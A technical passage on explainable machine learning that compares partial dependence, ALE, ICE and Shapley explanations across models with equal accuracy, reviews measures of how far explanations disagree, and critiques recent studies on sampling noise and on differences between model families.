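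ALE profiles are harder to interpret when features interact. For the model x₁ · x₂, with standard normal features and a correlation of ρ, the PD profile for x₁ is flat at zero. The model's average slope in x₁ among cases with x₁ = z is ρz, so the ALE profile is the parabola ρ(z² − 1)/2. (Apley gives it without the factor of one half.) Apley considers it unclear whether either profile is meaningful here, and recommends looking at the two features together. The ALE profile for rooms has the same problem. It gets steeper because larger flats are in better districts, not because a third room adds more than a second in the same district.

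This may be why ALE showed no clear advantage in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison on 13 real datasets. The summed ALE profiles reproduced the models with an average R² of 0.713, compared with 0.702 for PD, a difference that chance could easily explain. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE benefited from the dependence between features but did worse because of the interactions, though their experiment could not separate the two effects. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose restricted designs for ALE plots, as well as importance measures that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

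### Three models that agree on all the data

In the following example, x₂ always equals x₁, which is standard normal. The models x₁, x₂ and x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)² then make identical predictions for every case that can occur. The table shows their profiles at a value z and their Shapley attributions for a case where both features equal x:

| Explanation | Model x₁ | Model x₂ | Model x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|
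| PD profile for x₁ | z | 0 | z + z² + 1 |
| PD profile for x₂ | 0 | z | z² + 1 |
| ALE profile for x₁ | z | 0 | z |
| ALE profile for x₂ | 0 | z | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley attributions of x₁ and x₂ | x and 0 | 0 and x | x and 0 |
| Conditional Shapley attributions of x₁ and x₂ | x/2 and x/2 | x/2 and x/2 | x/2 and x/2 |

The third model's PD profile for x₁ is the average of z + (z − x₂)² over all values of x₂. Since x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average is z + z² + 1. The squared difference is zero for every real case, but it changes the profile from a straight line to a parabola that falls for all z below −0.5.

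ALE removes this conflict because the slope of (x₁ − x₂)² is 2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero wherever the features are equal, so the third model has the same ALE profiles as the first. But the first two models still conflict. To measure the slope for x₁, the analyst has to change x₁ slightly while holding x₂ fixed, and the data contain no examples of that change. The data determine only what happens when both features move together. For any smooth model that predicts z whenever both features equal z, the two slopes must therefore add up to 1 at those points, but any pair of slopes with that sum is possible.

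The first and third models have equal marginal Shapley attributions only because the squared term is symmetric in the two features, so its effects cancel when Shapley's rule averages over the two orders. Replacing the squared term with x₁(x₁ − x₂) leaves the prediction for every real case unchanged, but the attributions become x + (x² − 1)/2 for x₁ and (1 − x²)/2 for x₂. At x = 2, the attributions are 3.5 and −1.5, although the prediction is only 2 above average.

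Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can also abuse this freedom deliberately.

### Why the conditional attributions agree

In the conditional version, the payoff for a set S of known features is the average prediction among real cases with those values:

V(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

If two models make the same prediction for every case that can occur, these averages are equal for every S. Shapley's rule uses only the payoffs, so the attributions are equal too. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give this as a reason to prefer the conditional version. (The "data manifold" is the set of combinations that can occur.)

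Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the result to models with different predictions. Shapley's rule is linear, so the difference between the attributions of f and g is the attribution of f − g. When the features are revealed one at a time in a fixed order, each step changes the expected value of f − g. These changes are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of f − g, which is at most d². Averaging over all orders cannot increase this total. The mean squared difference between the two models' conditional attributions, summed over all features, is therefore at most d², and at most 4r² if the models have equal MSE.

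This bound contains no density ratio and holds however strongly the features depend on each other. For the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ at a correlation of 0.9, d² is 0.8, and the squared differences between attributions add up to 0.48 in the conditional version but 8 in the marginal one. Because the bound is an average over cases, two models can still have quite different conditional attributions for an unusual case, where few similar cases constrain their predictions.

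The drawback of this agreement is that features get credit even when the model ignores them. In the table, x₂ gets half the credit in a model that doesn't contain it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in a linear model of five-year mortality for 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, but not to the model, the conditional method gave it credit and gave the other features less. The marginal method gave body mass index no credit.

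### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that only the marginal version is right. They treat the model as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an analyst sets it to a value and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, which is the marginal calculation. The analyst does not need to know how the features influence each other in the world, because the intervention changes the numbers that go into the model, not the person or flat they describe. Under this view, any nonzero attribution to a feature the model does not use is an error.

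Frye and colleagues reply that running a model on impossible inputs is not a controlled experiment, because nobody trained the model to handle them. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value of 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of cases, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model trained to detect these outliers classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and about two thirds failed when there was more. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal calculation failed because it mixes values from different cases, which creates new outliers.

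This experiment favours the conditional version partly because Frye and colleagues define the correct answer as the features that make a case unusual in the data, which depends on how the features normally vary together. Janzing and colleagues instead ask how the model's output responds to its inputs, and the marginal attributions show this even when the response is strange.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. In their first example, a bank's model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model the marginal attribution is how much the model's output changes when a feature is set to its mean. The test therefore confirms that marginal attributions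 are useful for changing the model's output, but it does not show that the applicant's real risk would fall.

In their second example, the biology matters more than the model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a lasso model, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, achieved a similar result with marginal attributions. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

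The conditional version also requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, which is hard to estimate. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that if an analyst averages over the rows that match the known values, usually only the case itself matches when the features are continuous. The first feature to become known then accounts for the whole prediction in every order, so all features get the same attribution. Yeh and colleagues prove that a flexible model trained to predict the payoffs, one of the methods Frye and colleagues use, converges to the same result. They propose a third kind of payoff that takes into account both the model and the density of the data.

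Frye and colleagues trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features in a survey of drug use, and averaged how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional attributions of a single forest trained on all ten. This supports the claim that conditional attributions for an accurate model describe how informative the features are, but the data had only ten yes-or-no features, which made matching rows easy to find.

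Researchers still disagree about which version should be standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the marginal version, and that two packages for conditional Shapley importance lack confidence intervals with established guarantees. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third version the clearest, although it draws every unknown feature separately and so produces more impossible combinations than the marginal version.

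TreeSHAP also has an option that is meant to imitate the conditional version by following the paths through each tree. The two options gave practically the same results on Selbæk and Hammer's real datasets. But Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's attributions roughly follow the marginal ones, so this similarity doesn't show that the choice of version is unimportant.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) suggests splitting the attribution into a part from the model and a part from the dependence between features. For the model x₁ in the table, all of x₂'s conditional credit would then come from the dependence.

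Chen and colleagues point out that the two versions coincide when features are independent, and suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors. This works for the three models in the table. With s as the average of x₁ and x₂, and t as half their difference, the models become s + t, s − t and s + t + 4t². Because t is always zero in the data, the PD calculation uses only combinations of s and t that occur there. All three models then have the same PD profile for s, a straight line with a slope of 1. But the profile describes a change in both features together, so it cannot show which of them a model uses.

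## How disagreement between explanations is measured

A small table can show that models A and B conflict about the number of rooms, but comparing hundreds of models on dozens of features requires a score for each pair of models. Researchers use several scores, which often rank the same pairs differently because explanations can differ in the size, direction or order of feature effects.

### Measures for profiles

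*Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) compares three measures. Here g₁ and g₂ are two models' profiles of the same feature, and g₁′ and g₂′ are their slopes. The integrals run from the feature's lowest observed value to its highest.

L2 distance = √ ∫ (g₁(v) − g₂(v))² dv

L2 distance between slopes = √ ∫ (g₁′(v) − g₂′(v))² dv

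PDI = share of the range on which g₁′(v) and g₂′(v) have different signs

Kobylińska and colleagues introduced the profile disparity index (PDI), which runs from 0 to 1, while the two L2 distances have no upper limit. None of the slope measures works for a categorical feature such as a district's name, so for these features the researchers compare the predicted values directly.

The three measures behave differently for the Rashomon couple, the line 1.268x and the step 0.732 · sign(x). The L2 distance between the two functions over the range from −1 to 1 is 0.54. (This is √2 times the 0.379 calculated earlier, because the integral is not divided by the width of the range.) Away from the jump, the slopes are 1.268 and 0, and this difference alone would give an L2 distance between slopes of 1.79. But the jump has no finite slope, so a program that estimates slopes from neighbouring grid points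 gets a distance that depends on the grid, about 10 if the points are 0.02 apart and about 33 if they are 0.002 apart.

Although both profiles rise overall, the PDI is 1, the highest possible value, because it compares the signs of the slopes and counts a zero slope as different from a positive one. Adding 0.001x to the step would make it rise everywhere and reduce the PDI to 0, while barely changing the predictions. Two profiles that run in opposite directions, such as 0.1x and −0.1x, also have a PDI of 1.

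The L2 distance has the opposite weakness. It is only 0.16 between 0.1x and −0.1x, which disagree about the direction of the effect, but more than three times as large between the line and the step, which agree about it.

Kobylińska and colleagues tested the measures on eight synthetic scenarios, with 100 pairs of noisy profiles in each:

| Scenario | Profiles compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two linear models, one of which also uses a second feature | PDI of 0 |
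| 2 | Two smooth profiles that both rise | PDI of 0, but the slope distance differs clearly from scenario 1 |
| 3 | Nearly identical profiles with slight noise | PDI close to 0; the L2 distance also works well |
| 4 | Like scenario 1, but with random forests | PDI raised somewhat by small steps |
| 5 and 6 | Clearly different relationships | PDI clearly higher than in scenarios 1 to 4 |
| 7 | A simple decision tree and a line that follow the same trend | High PDI and slope distance, low L2 distance |
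| 8 | Opposite relationships | Highest median on all three measures; PDI mostly 1 |

They conclude that no measure is best in every scenario. The PDI separated similar from different relationships most clearly, but the L2 distance suits stepped or strongly oscillating profiles better. In a benchmark on four medical datasets, they therefore used the L2 distance for heart disease, where most profiles oscillated, and the PDI for the other three. This is reasonable when looking for unusual models, but it means the scores cannot be compared across datasets.

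### Measures for attributions

An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Krishna and colleagues asked their 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two such lists. Of the 25, 21 counted a difference in the top features, 19 a difference in signs, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the order of particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds rank-biased overlap, which combines the overlap between two rankings at every depth and gives more weight to the top.

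Suppose that two models give four features the attributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2). The measures give these scores:

| Measure | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Share of the k largest attributions, ignoring sign, that belong to the same features | 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2, 0.67 for k = 3 |
| Sign agreement | The same share, counting only features with the same sign in both | Same as above, since all signs are positive |
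| Rank agreement | The same share, counting only features in the same position | 0 for every k |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where d is a feature's difference in rank and m the number of features | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that are in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Weighted average of the top-k overlaps | 0.70 |
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.2 |

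For the rank correlation, each feature moves by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the result is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The two explanations therefore agree completely by top-2 overlap, partly by rank correlation and not at all by top-1 overlap. Top-1 overlap is more useful to someone who wants to know the main reason for a prediction, and top-2 overlap to someone who will check both leading features anyway.

The rank correlation also depends on whether features are ranked by the signed values of their attributions or by their absolute values. The attributions (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) have a rank correlation of 1 by absolute value but 0.5 by signed value. Top-k overlap also uses only absolute values, so it would not show that the second feature lowers one prediction and raises the other.

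Twenty-four of the 25 data scientists told Krishna and colleagues that values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. This is a good reason to avoid Euclidean distance when the methods differ, but not when the same method, with the same background, explains two models of the same outcome. Both attributions are then in the units of the prediction, so a $300 difference in the credit for rooms means the same in either model.

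### Identical profiles with opposite attributions

Two models can agree perfectly on one kind of explanation and still conflict on another. Suppose that the best predictor is f⋆ = x₁, that x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and that the two models are

f = x₁ + c · x₁x₂ and g = x₁ − c · x₁x₂

Both models have an excess error of c², because x₁²x₂² averages 1. They differ from f⋆ by equal and opposite amounts, so they are as far apart as the 2r bound allows.

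The two models have identical partial dependence profiles. If x₁ is set to v, the interaction term becomes ±c · v · x₂, which averages to zero, so both profiles for x₁ are the line v. If x₂ is set to v, both x₁ and ±c · v · x₁ average to zero, so both profiles for x₂ are flat. The L2 distances and the PDI are therefore zero for both features. The accumulated local effects profiles are also identical, so they do not reveal the conflict.

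For the Shapley attributions, the payoff is 0 when nothing is known, x₁ when only x₁ is known, 0 when only x₂ is known, and the full prediction when both are known. Averaging over the two orders gives:

| Model | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f | x₁ + c · x₁x₂/2 | c · x₁x₂/2 |
| g | x₁ − c · x₁x₂/2 | −c · x₁x₂/2 |

The attribution of x₂ has opposite signs in the two models unless one of the features is zero. When c = 0.5 and both features equal 1, x₂ raises the prediction by 0.25 in f and lowers it by 0.25 in g. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional attributions are the same, and off-distribution inputs do not cause the conflict.

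Some attribution measures also fail to detect the conflict. With c = 0.5, x₁ has the larger attribution in both models in about 95 per cent of cases, so the top-1 overlap is nearly perfect. Analysts often summarise a feature's importance as the average size of its attributions. This average is the same in both models for x₁, and also for x₂, where it is c/π, or 0.16. The conflict shows only in the signs of the two models' attributions for each case, or in the distance between them.

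Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show where the conflict comes from. In f, each case's curve for x₂ is a straight line with slope c · x₁, so it rises when x₁ is positive and falls when x₁ is negative. In g, the slope is −c · x₁, so each curve tilts the opposite way. Averaging the curves cancels the slopes in both models, which leaves the two flat profiles.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting these curves because a PD profile can hide such effects. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell steeply with x₂ if x₃ was negative and rose equally steeply otherwise. A boosted model fitted to these data had an almost flat PD profile for x₂, but its ICE curves clearly rose or fell. They found a similar pattern in a random forest fitted to Boston house prices. The PD profile for house age was nearly flat, but predicted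 prices tended to rise with age in areas where houses had many rooms and to fall in areas where they had few.

To make such patterns easier to see, Goldstein and colleagues shift all curves so that they start at the same point, and colour them by a second feature. Without colour, the shifted curves for x₂ form the same fan of rising and falling lines in f and g. Colouring them by x₁ shows that the cases with positive x₁ are at the top of the fan in f and at the bottom in g. An analyst can also measure the conflict directly by calculating the PDI for each case's pair of curves and then averaging the results. For x₂ this average is 1, although the PDI of the averaged curves is 0.

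Attributions can also fail to reveal a conflict between profiles, as with the models x₁ and x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)² in the example with two identical features.

### Choices that change the score

The L2 distance between two profiles depends on the feature's units. Recording the feature in metres instead of kilometres multiplies this distance by about 32 and divides the distance between the profiles' slopes by the same factor. Dividing the integral by the width of the feature's range before taking the root fixes this for the L2 distance. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the outcome then makes distances comparable across datasets. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) instead divided some of their Euclidean distances by the largest one observed, so a single unusual pair of models can make all the others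 look similar.

Scaling each model's attributions to sum to 1 can hide a real difference between models. If the true function is 1.5(x₁ + x₂), the models x₁ + x₂ and 2(x₁ + x₂) have equal MSE. Their scaled attributions are identical, even though each feature has twice the effect in the second model.

All three profile measures give each part of the range the same weight, however few cases it contains. If 95 per cent of the cases lie in the lowest tenth of a feature's range, a reversal that affects all of them adds only 0.1 to the PDI. Averaging over observed values instead of the range counts every case equally.

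Rank correlation can be low even when two models agree on the important features, because it gives as much weight to the order of the last two features as to the order of the first two. Suppose two models rank the same two of ten features first and second, and the other eight have attributions close to zero, in random order. The expected rank correlation is 0.49. If one model happens to rank those eight in the reverse order of the other, the correlation is −0.02.

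One remedy is to treat all features outside the top k as tied. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) gives each of them the average of the remaining ranks, (m + k + 1)/2, and adds up the differences in rank between the two explanations. However, it breaks ties at the edge of the top k alphabetically, so two explanations can agree only because of the features' names. Treating all features with attributions below a threshold as tied would avoid this.

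A PDI averaged over features has the same problem, because a reversal between two almost flat profiles counts as much as one between two steep ones. When a model lacks a feature, Kobylińska and colleagues use a flat profile for it, so the feature's PDI is 1 wherever the other model's profile has any slope.

The top-k overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features. For two random rankings of m features, it is k/m. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features in the COMPAS data, which gives an expected overlap of 0.71. The actual overlap cannot be lower than 0.6, because two sets of five out of seven must share at least three. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features. The overlap varied with this choice, but the order of the training conditions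 stayed broadly the same. They suggest that accidental agreement is more likely for images, where the top 10 per cent contains about 307 values. But the larger number of values cannot explain a higher average overlap, because the overlap expected by chance is 10 per cent for any number of features.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) counts a disagreement between two explanations as substantial if their rank correlation is below 0.5. Raising this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of substantial disagreements from 18 to 58 per cent. A fixed threshold is also easier to reach by chance when a dataset has fewer features, and the datasets in the study had between 4 and 856. Two random rankings reach a correlation of 0.5 about one time in five with 4 features, but practically never with 856.

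Averaging each model's attributions over cases before comparing them can cancel out a conflict, as with f and g. Measuring the distance between the two models' attributions for each case and then averaging the distances avoids this, but the average cannot distinguish a small difference in every case from a large one in a few. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting any averaged attribution along with either the spread or how often each feature is among the top k.

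### Noise in the explanation of a single model

Analysts usually estimate an explanation from a sample, so two calculations for the same model can give different results. Part of the measured disagreement between two models can therefore come from sampling.

For PD profiles, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate the variance due to training from the variance due to the rows used in the average. At any value v, the second part is

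estimation variance = (variance of the ICE curves at v) / n

If the profile is centred at zero, only differences in the shape of the curves count, and the estimation variance is zero for a feature without interactions.

In the example with c = 0.5, the centred ICE curves for x₂ have a standard deviation of 0.5 at v = 1, so with 1,000 rows the estimated profile has a standard error of 0.016 at that point. The true profile is flat, but the estimated one has a slope of c times the sample average of x₁, which is rarely exactly zero. The slope for g has the same size and the opposite sign, so the estimated PDI is 1 although the true profiles are identical. Comparing f with itself on two separate samples also gives a PDI of 1 half the time. A PDI for two nearly flat profiles means little unless their slopes are clearly larger than their standard errors.

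Shapley attributions have two further sources of noise, the sampling of feature subsets and the sampling of background rows. An exact calculation uses every subset and every row, but KernelSHAP, a method that works for any model, fits a regression to a sample of subsets, and analysts often use only about 100 background rows. In a linear model, the background affects a feature's attribution only through the feature's average. With 100 random rows, that average has a standard error of a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. If two independent standardised features have weights of 1 and attributions of 0.50 and 0.55, drawing another 100 rows could easily reverse their order.

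Müller and colleagues calculated ten KernelSHAP explanations for each case and measured the distances between them. For 99 neural networks that classify dry beans by 16 features, the average distance fell from 0.61 with 25 sampled subsets, the default in the software they used, to 0.16 with 125. For breast cancer data with 30 features, 25 subsets gave average distances in the tens of thousands, because a regression cannot determine 30 attributions from 25 points. They found that some networks needed more subsets than others, and they used 300 when comparing models.

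Hwang and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement comes from retraining the model and how much from the explanation method. They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on four classification datasets. One random seed controlled the training, and another controlled which 100 background rows the explanation method used. They measured each effect by varying its seed while holding the other fixed. Each comparison used five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations per case.

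On the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), retraining generally changed the explanations more than the choice of background rows did. On the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each), the choice of background rows changed them more, probably because more training data makes the models more alike, while the background stayed at 100 rows.

For one of the neural networks, the noise affected even the most important feature. On the larger credit dataset, two explanations of the same prediction by the same trained model had different top features in 43 per cent of comparisons, compared with 4 to 6 per cent on the small datasets. The large dataset had only ten features and the calculation could cover all 1,024 subsets, so the background rows were probably almost the only cause of these differences. In a case from the smaller credit dataset, the model gave an applicant a 94 per cent probability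 of being a bad risk. The main contributors to this prediction were the credit amount, existing credits and loan length in one run, and savings, the current account and credit history in another.

Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49 to 19 per cent on the large credit dataset. But even with 100 rows, explaining the dataset's 9,000 test cases a single time took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Using 100 cluster centres instead of random rows made the results far more stable, but put them three to eight times as far from the results for the full training data. Repeated runs can therefore give very similar results that differ from the ones the analyst wanted.

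TreeSHAP explains tree models without sampling feature subsets. Thackshanaramana ran it ten times on the same input, got the same result each time, and concluded that the disagreement between models was not noise. This check covers only the tree models. The study explained its logistic regressions using KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples, so comparisons between a tree model and a logistic regression could still contain some noise.

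### Setting a baseline

A distance of 0.2 or an overlap of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hwang and colleagues used random models as baselines. For rankings, they shuffled a common order slightly and calculated how much two such rankings differ on average. For Euclidean distances, they divided a fixed total of 0.4 among the features at random, again around a common pattern.

By these baselines, almost no pairs of explanations differed substantially in Euclidean distance with 100 or more background rows, but many differed in their top three features. Hwang and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distance can give an illusion of stability. But the contrast depends partly on the baselines. For the large credit dataset, their formula sets the Euclidean threshold at about 0.125, while explanations computed with random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those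 computed with the full training data. For the top three features, the threshold was so low that any change in the set exceeded it.

The models themselves provide a more direct baseline. An analyst can explain each model several times with different background samples and compare the distances within a model to those between models. If the estimates are unbiased and the samples independent, noise adds to the squared distance in a known way:

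squared distance between the models = average squared distance between their estimates − ½ · (average squared distance within A + average squared distance within B)

For example, suppose the average squared distance is 0.05 between an estimate for model A and one for model B, 0.03 between two estimates for A, and 0.01 between two estimates for B. Noise then accounts for 0.02 of the 0.05, which is the average of the two within-model distances, and the remaining 0.03 is due to the difference between the models.

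Explaining both models with the same background rows reduces the noise further. In two linear models, the difference between a feature's attributions equals the difference between its weights multiplied by the distance of the feature's value from its background average. If the weights are equal, the attributions are too, whichever rows the analyst draws. Repeating the comparison with several shared backgrounds shows whether the result depends on which rows are drawn.

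This subtraction doesn't work for rank measures, but the analyst can still compare how often explanations differ within one model and between two. On the large credit dataset, repeated explanations of the same model had different top features 43 per cent of the time, so a rate of 45 per cent between two models would be little evidence that the models differ.

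## How often trained models disagree, and what drives it

Most studies of how often trained models disagree about their features compare classifiers, not regression models with equal MSE. They select models with similar accuracy (the share of cases labelled correctly), or look only at cases to which the models give the same label. Such models can still have very different MSEs. If the true outcome is 1, models that score it 0.51 and 0.99 both give the right label at a cut-off of 0.5, but their squared errors are 0.24 and 0.0001. Differences in scores could therefore cause some of the disagreement between classifiers, and requiring equal MSE would limit those differences.

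Regression studies are rare. Two examples are the volatility forecasts by Cortesi and colleagues and a 2026 paper on scientific discovery, which shares the title *Position* with the 2024 paper on explainable AI. The 2026 paper compared models that had near-optimal test MSEs and differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Most of the true slopes were around 0.1, and the paper counts a variance of more than 0.01 across seeds as a material difference. This limit is sensible because a variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so if the fitted slopes were normally distributed around a true slope of 0.1, about one model in six would have the wrong sign. In a genetics example, the models' answers to a what-if question about two parents also varied with the seed, but much less once the models were given the kind of cross used in the experiment.

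### Different kinds of model, same label

Thackshanaramana compared model families on 24 classification datasets with between 208 and 45,211 cases. Each dataset was used to train four tree-based models (a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and one linear model (logistic regression), with three random seeds each, for 360 models in total. Thackshanaramana then calculated Shapley attributions for test cases that all five models gave the same label, and compared every pair of models by the rank correlation of their attributions. The 9,351 cases gave 93,510 comparisons.

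The average rank correlation was 0.57, and 35.4 per cent of comparisons were below 0.5. It depended strongly on which models were in the pair:

| Pair | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosting programs | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a boosting program | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and a tree-based model | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, while pairs with one tree-based and one linear model averaged 0.42. Linear models with other penalties and loss functions gave similar results. Their correlations were 0.76 to 0.83 with each other but only 0.39 to 0.47 with the tree-based models.

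A smaller comparison added neural networks:

| Pair | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other barely more than either agreed with a tree-based or linear model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to randomness in network training and acknowledges that the result complicates the claim that model family determines the explanation.

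The models also disagreed about which features mattered most. In 76.8 per cent of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed in at least one place, and in 8.0 per cent they had none in common. A swap between third and fourth place is enough to count as a difference, so the first figure makes the disagreement seem more serious than it is.

A case study of the Adult dataset, which records people's incomes and personal details, found a much larger conflict. For 200 people to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression explanation. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated as high-risk, the main feature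 was prior convictions in XGBoost (38 per cent of the attribution) and age in logistic regression (42 per cent).

### Whether the model family is the cause

Logistic regression was less accurate than the tree-based models, averaging 0.792 compared with 0.818 to 0.827. The study counts all five models as members of the Rashomon set, but a tolerance of 3 percentage points would exclude logistic regression based on its average accuracy. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent, because the accuracies the study lists for each dataset average 0.90, well above the mean of any of the five models.

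The models were not equivalent in their predictions either. Thackshanaramana defines two models as equivalent if they give the same label to every case in a dataset, but applies this condition only to the cases explained in the experiment. On average, all five models agreed on 68.3 per cent of test cases. Even where the labels matched, the scores that Shapley attributions explain could be far apart.

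The explanation method also changed with the model family, from TreeSHAP for the tree-based models to KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Every comparison between a tree-based and a linear model is therefore also a comparison between two explanation programs, which can fill in unknown features differently. Thackshanaramana reports that the variance between repeated KernelSHAP runs was only 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But CNAE-9, the dataset with the most features, has 856, and KernelSHAP's 1,000 sampled subsets are barely enough to estimate that many attributions by regression. The share of comparisons below 0.5 was 61.4 per cent on this dataset and 12.3 per cent on one with four features, and some of that difference could be noise.

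The study also repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each case. It applied the same LIME procedure to both model families, and the difference between tree pairs and tree-linear pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP on all datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller difference to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more linear. That may be right, but the difference would also be smaller with LIME if the use of two SHAP programs had caused part of the larger one.

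SHAP explainers can also differ in which model output they explain. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), the explainers returned values in log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost but in probabilities for five other classifiers, so the paper compares only each feature's share of a model's total attribution. These shares are on a common scale, but log-odds do not convert linearly to probabilities, so the choice of output can still change the ranking of features.

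To rule out randomness in training as the cause, Thackshanaramana fixed the training and test cases on 20 datasets and compared XGBoost models that differed only in their seed. The rank correlation between these models' attributions was exactly 1.000. Between XGBoost and logistic regression, the correlation averaged 0.37 and was below 0.5 in 61.9 per cent of comparisons. Thackshanaramana regards this as the study's central result, because the whole difference seems to come from the model family.

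But *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless the program trains on random subsets of rows and columns. XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default, and the main study used default settings. If this experiment did too, changing the seed had no effect, and each XGBoost model was compared with an identical copy of itself, which guarantees a perfect correlation. A fairer baseline is the main study's average correlation of 0.68 between different tree-based models, which reduces the effect of changing the model family from 0.63 to 0.31.

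Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that more data cannot remove the difference between the attributions of tree-based and linear models. The proof assumes that the true relation contains an interaction, which tree-based models can learn but linear models cannot represent. As the data grow, the tree-based models' attributions converge to those of the best predictor, but the linear model's cannot.

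This does not apply to models with equal MSE. With enough data, the MSE of a flexible tree-based model approaches the noise variance, while the linear model always has some excess error. Their different explanations then reflect a difference in accuracy that a large test set would reveal.

The theorem also wrongly states that the difference vanishes when the true relation has no interactions. Suppose that f⋆ = x₁² + x₂, with independent standard normal features. The best linear model is 1 + x₂, because x₁² has no linear relation to x₁. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the Shapley attributions are 3 and 1 for f⋆ but 0 and 1 for the linear model. The ranking reverses without any interaction, because a linear model cannot represent the curve either.

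An apparent effect of model family may come from how the models represent categorical inputs. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) compared twelve model families that predict whether the immune system will respond to a mutated protein fragment from a tumour. Two of the inputs are categories: the mutated gene and the type of HLA, the molecule that presents the fragment to immune cells. In the five families that fit a separate coefficient for each category, the gene received 69 to 82 per cent of the total attribution and the HLA type 8 to 14 per cent. A decision tree relied on the HLA type, and the gene received no attribution.

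The five families were three linear models, a neural network and a support vector machine, so the models did not divide into linear and flexible ones. The same thing may have happened in the Adult case, where XGBoost's top three features were all categorical, while logistic regression's were two numeric features and a binary one. If a program encodes occupations as arbitrary numbers, a tree can separate them with several splits, but a linear model has only one slope for all of them.

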